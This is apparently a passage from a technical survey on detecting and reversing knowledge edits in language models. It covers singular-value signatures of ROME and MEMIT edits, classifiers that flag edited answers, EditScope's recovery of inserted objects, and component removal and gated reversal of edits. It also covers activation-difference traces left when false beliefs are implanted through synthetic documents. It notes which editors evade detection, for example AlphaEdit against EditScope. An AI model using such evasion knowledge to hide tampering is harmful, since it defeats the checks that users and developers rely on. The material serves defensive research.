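The edit stands out in this example because it is much larger than anything in $W$. It would not stand out if $W$ already had singular values of 100. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found this difference between real models in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. They compared the directions of ROME's change with those of the largest component of the edited matrix. The cosine similarity was 0.98 in GPT2-XL and 0.77 in GPT-J, but only 0.20 in Llama3-8B, where the edit was spread over several of the largest components.

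The similarity between rows varies in the same way. In the two GPT models, more than 80% of the rows of the update matrix point in the same direction, and the average cosine between rows of the edited matrix rises greatly, by a factor of more than 175 for one relation in GPT2-XL. In Llama3-8B, about half the rows point one way and half the other, so their effects on the average largely cancel. A user could therefore detect an edit to GPT-J by checking row similarity alone, but would miss an edit to Llama3-8B.

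### Classifying an answer as edited

Another way to find an edit is to examine what the model computes as it answers. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trains a classifier to tell whether an answer comes from an edit or from pretraining. The researchers edited GPT-J and GPT2-XL with four methods and kept only the edits that also worked on a reworded prompt. The classifier's inputs are the last-layer hidden state of the prompt's final token and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. It trains on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

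The table gives F1 scores. MALMEN, like MEND, uses a second network to predict the weight change, but it handles many edits at once.

| Editor | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT2-XL, zsRE | GPT2-XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
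| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |

In the control, which uses the same facts in an unedited model, the classifier scores close to chance, so it isn't just picking up a difference between the two sets of facts. Much of the signal is the model's confidence, since ROME makes the new answer far more probable than most answers learned in pretraining. MEND makes unedited answers more probable too, which probably explains why its edits are harder to detect.

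A user who suspects tampering won't have a list of known edits to train a classifier on, but can make their own edits and train on those. Classifiers trained on edits to the original GPT models did about as well on edits to instruction-tuned versions. For ROME on zsRE, the F1 score was 95 on the instruction-tuned GPT2-XL and 96.6 on the original. When the dataset also changed, the scores fell to between 83 and 91 for ROME, and to 6.8 in one case for MALMEN.

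This user still has to know which editing method to imitate and which facts to check. High confidence also isn't specific to changed weights. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied false facts inserted through the prompt, which doesn't change the weights. They detected these insertions with F1 scores above 80, using only the ten highest next-token probabilities.

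### Reading the new answer from the weights

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* removes the need for a list of suspect facts. Its tracing method, EditScope, is designed to recover the edited fact's new object from an edited weight matrix. If an edit changed the Space Needle's location to Paris, EditScope should output "Paris".

EditScope treats the edited matrix as the input. The prompt is always the same five new tokens, which have no meaning. During training, Youssef and colleagues put each edited matrix into the model in turn and trained other weights, usually the rest of the edited layer, until the model produced the object from that matrix's edit. They used 600 matrices from ROME edits covering 20 relations, then tested the model on matrices it hadn't seen.

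EditScope identified the correct object for 99.4% of the test matrices from GPT2-XL, 97.6% from GPT-J, 96.5% from Llama3-8B and 91.2% from Qwen2.5-7B. For relations that weren't in the training set, its accuracy was at least 87%. Youssef and colleagues attribute this accuracy mainly to overfitting, because ROME makes the new object so probable that the model can produce it without the subject or the question.

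To investigate an edit, EditScope needs neither the original matrix nor the editing prompt. But training it requires hundreds of known edits to the same model, and the most natural way to make those is to start from an unedited copy. Someone with that copy could find the changed matrix by subtraction, but would need more than subtraction to identify the object.

The object is also only part of the fact. A separate classifier predicted the relation from 30 options and was right 65% of the time for GPT2-XL and 27% for Llama3-8B, compared with about 4% for guessing. Neither method identifies the subject, so a user might learn that an edit inserted "Paris" as a location without learning whose location it changed.

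EditScope's accuracy varies widely across other editors. On MEMIT edits, it identifies the object 91.2% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 66.2% for Mistral-7B. On AlphaEdit edits, it does so only 1.9% of the time for GPT2-XL and 2.8% for Llama3-8B, so an attacker could evade it by using AlphaEdit.

### Removing an edit without the original weights

To reverse an edit, Youssef and colleagues remove the largest components of the edited matrix, as in the small example. If the singular values $\sigma_i$ run from largest to smallest, the repaired matrix is

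$$\tilde{W}^{(k)} = \sum_{i>k} \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{T}$$

where $k$ is the number of components removed, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the vectors that make up component $i$. This requires no training and no information about the edit. The table gives results for 310 ROME edits, as percentages. An answer counts as restored if its first token matches the original model's.

| Result | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
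|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer restored, $k=1$ | 87.1 | 32.3 | 5.5 | 31.9 |
| Original answer restored, $k=15$ | 93.9 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 62.6 |
| Edited answer still given, $k=15$ | 1.0 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 24.5 |

GPT2-XL at $k=11$ has the best result of any model, 94.5%. The differences at $k=1$ match the earlier measurements, since one component holds nearly the whole edit in GPT2-XL but not in Llama3-8B. In every model, some answers are neither the edited one nor the original. For example, after an edit changed Doug Paisley's citizenship to Belgium, the repaired Llama3-8B answered the United States, while the original model had answered Canada.

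Removing 15 components seems to do little other harm. On six standard language tasks, repaired copies of Llama3-8B performed about as well as the edited copies. Removing components changes a model's output less when the matrix is unedited, which gives users a simple test for tampering. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 components and had the model continue 100 unrelated texts each time. GPT-J gave an average of 1.37 different continuations per text with its original weights and 2.46 after an edit. The averages for Llama3-8B were 1.36 and 1.84.

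MEMIT and AlphaEdit are harder to reverse because they change several matrices. With single MEMIT edits, the best choice of $k$ restored 55% of the answers in Qwen2.5-7B and 75% in Mistral-7B. With AlphaEdit, removing 475 components from each edited matrix restored 81% of the answers in GPT2-XL, and removing 2,162 restored 64% in Llama3-8B. A user wouldn't know the best $k$ in advance, since finding it requires comparing the answers with those of the original model.

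The return of the old answers suggests that the edits hadn't erased them. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) supports this for ROME and MEMIT by training a single mask that switches off part of the edited weights, typically less than 10%. The mask reversed over 80% of the edits it was trained on and over 70% of edits not used in training. One mask shouldn't work for so many edits if each overwrote its fact in a different way. The paper concludes that the edits share a structure that suppresses the old fact without deleting it, which would also help explain why old answers sometimes resurface when a question gets at the fact in a different way.

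### Undoing some edits and keeping others

Removing the largest components removes good edits along with bad ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to reverse only the edits on a given list. They suppose that each edit depends on a few entries of the largest singular vectors, so shrinking those entries would reverse that edit and leave the others in place.

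Their method takes the 256 or 512 largest components of the edited matrix and multiplies every entry of their vectors by a gate, a number between 0 and 1:

$$W_{\text{rev}} = W_{\text{rest}} + (U \odot G_u)\,\Sigma\,(V \odot G_v)^{T}$$

The columns of $U$ and $V$ are the singular vectors, $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. $W_{\text{rest}}$ contains the smaller components, which stay unchanged. After applying the gates $G_u$ and $G_v$, the method rescales each column to its original length.

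Training sets the gates. Since the original model isn't available, the training target is the output of a copy of the edited model with all the large components removed. A penalty discourages changes at any token except the last token of the subject, where ROME and related methods make their edits. Without this penalty, the share of other edits that survive in a ROME-edited GPT2-XL falls from 74% to 23%.

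The next table shows the results when the method reverses 50 CounterFact edits at once in models with 100 or 1,000 edits. "Kept" is how often the model's next token still matches the edited model's on the other edits, and "restored" is how often it matches the original model's on the 50 reversed edits. Both are percentages, measured on reworded prompts. SimIE adjusts ROME's updates so that many edits in a row interfere less with each other.

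| Editor and model | 100 edits, kept | 100 edits, restored | 1,000 edits, kept | 1,000 edits, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimIE, GPT2-XL | 73 | 98 | 36 | 92 |
| SimIE, Llama3-8B | 80 | 74 | 63 | 81 |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 84 | 82 | 61 | 79 |
| MEMIT, Llama3-8B | 55 | 59 | 28 | 30 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 84 | 84 | 76 | 80 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama3-8B | 57 | 50 | 44 | 55 |

With 1,000 edits, the method still mostly restores the chosen facts but damages many more of the others. It weakens somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, though on Llama3-8B the results for MEMIT and AlphaEdit are already poor at 100. Jiang, Chen and colleagues suggest that edits share more entries as their number grows.

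The restored scores on reworded prompts overstate how well the reversal works, because some of the edits never changed the model's answers to those prompts. With MEMIT on GPT2-XL, the edited model already agreed with the unedited one on 47% of the 50 facts before any reversal. Restoration was also less complete on the prompts used to make the edits. After ROME edits, the method restored 96% of GPT2-XL's answers to reworded prompts but only 59% of its answers to the editing prompts. For Llama3-8B, the figures were 76% and 46%. A developer who checked only reworded prompts could believe that an edit was gone when it still affected the prompt used to make it.

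A simpler alternative is to edit the facts back, which Jiang, Chen and colleagues did using AlphaEdit with the same target outputs. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit usually preserved more of the other edits than the gates did, and nearly all of them when reversing a single fact. The gates did better mainly on zsRE when reversing 50 facts at once. For one bad edit, another edit is probably the easier fix. Both approaches require the developer to know already which facts are bad, so detection errors would carry over into the repair.

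### What training on documents leaves behind

These detection and reversal results all concern short facts that can be written as triples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found a different sort of trace in the activations, or hidden states, of models trained on text. Of the 33 narrowly finetuned models it studied, 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents, which Slocum and colleagues also used to implant beliefs.

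Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, needs the model from before the training as well as the one from after it. Both models read the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, which have nothing to do with the implanted fact. For each of the first five token positions $j$, the method averages the difference between their hidden states at the middle layer:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{n,j}\right), \qquad N = 10{,}000$$

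One way to interpret $\bar{\delta}_j$ is to insert it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and see which words the model then predicts. For Gemma 3 1B trained on false facts about baking cakes, these words included "Culinary" and the Korean word for "science". Another way is steering, which adds a multiple of $\bar{\delta}_j$ to the hidden states while the model writes. When steered, the same model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text headed "Cake Baking Method".

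Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what the training had been about. The agent could also ask the models five questions, and it identified the general subject in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the results was much less successful at identifying details. It reached one of the top two grades for only 30% of the models. For false facts, those grades required naming specific claims from the documents. For example, the agent would more often discover that a model had been trained on baking than that the model now recommends baking at 450°F.

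The likely cause is overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by always favouring that subject. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the component of the trained model's hidden states along $\bar{\delta}_j$ with the original model's. Predictions of the training documents got worse in all three models, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two.

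Mixing in other data removes most of the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 training documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding only 4,000 weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 the agents' average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the topic. In Qwen3 1.7B, some related words remained even with 80,000 added texts. Mixing in other data also weakened learning of the false facts, especially in Llama 3.2 1B. Using fewer training documents had a similar drawback.

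Researchers who want a realistic model therefore have a reason to mix in as much unrelated text as they can while still getting the model to learn the fact. Slocum and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text in their belief experiments, which probably removed much of this trace from their models, too. But a weak trace doesn't prove that a model resembles one that learned the fact normally, and Minder and colleagues warn that other differences may remain.

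### What should carry over to edited passages

No published work appears to test these detection or reversal methods on passages edited in with UnKE, AnyEdit or LoRA. Tests on models trained on thousands of documents aren't a good substitute, because those editors usually work from one passage. The following predictions are inferences from the form of each weight change.

AnyEdit built on MEMIT should leave a pattern much like MEMIT's. Each matrix in MEMIT's update has rank at most equal to the number of keys, and AnyEdit supplies one key per chunk. If AnyEdit cut the Penner passage into three chunks, the change to each edited matrix would have rank at most three. Removing the largest components might then disrupt recitation about as well as it reverses a small batch of MEMIT edits. EditScope would be harder to adapt because the target is a passage, not a single name.

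LoRA's change also has a low rank, at most $r$ in each matrix it alters. Someone with the original weights could recognise this immediately by subtracting them from the edited weights, since the difference would have rank 8 or less wherever LoRA had been applied with $r=8$. Without the original weights, recognising the change depends on whether it is large enough to stand out from the strongest directions already in the matrix.

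UnKE and the version of AnyEdit built on it retrain a whole layer, so they have no such limit. The change can spread over many directions in both the attention and MLP matrices, so removing a few large components is less likely to undo it.

Classifying answers by the model's confidence should work best on the editing query, because all of these editors make the passage very probable as the response to that query. It may often fail on questions about single facts, since a model that doesn't recall the fact gives no edited answer to detect. A user who doesn't know the editing query could therefore miss the edit.

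Activation differences may reveal a passage learned with LoRA, because every training step uses the same text. But an edit takes far fewer steps than training on 40,000 documents, so the trace could be faint. It should be even fainter after UnKE. If the preservation loss works, layer 7's output on unrelated web text is almost the same as before the edit, and so is the middle layer's, because the layers in between don't change.
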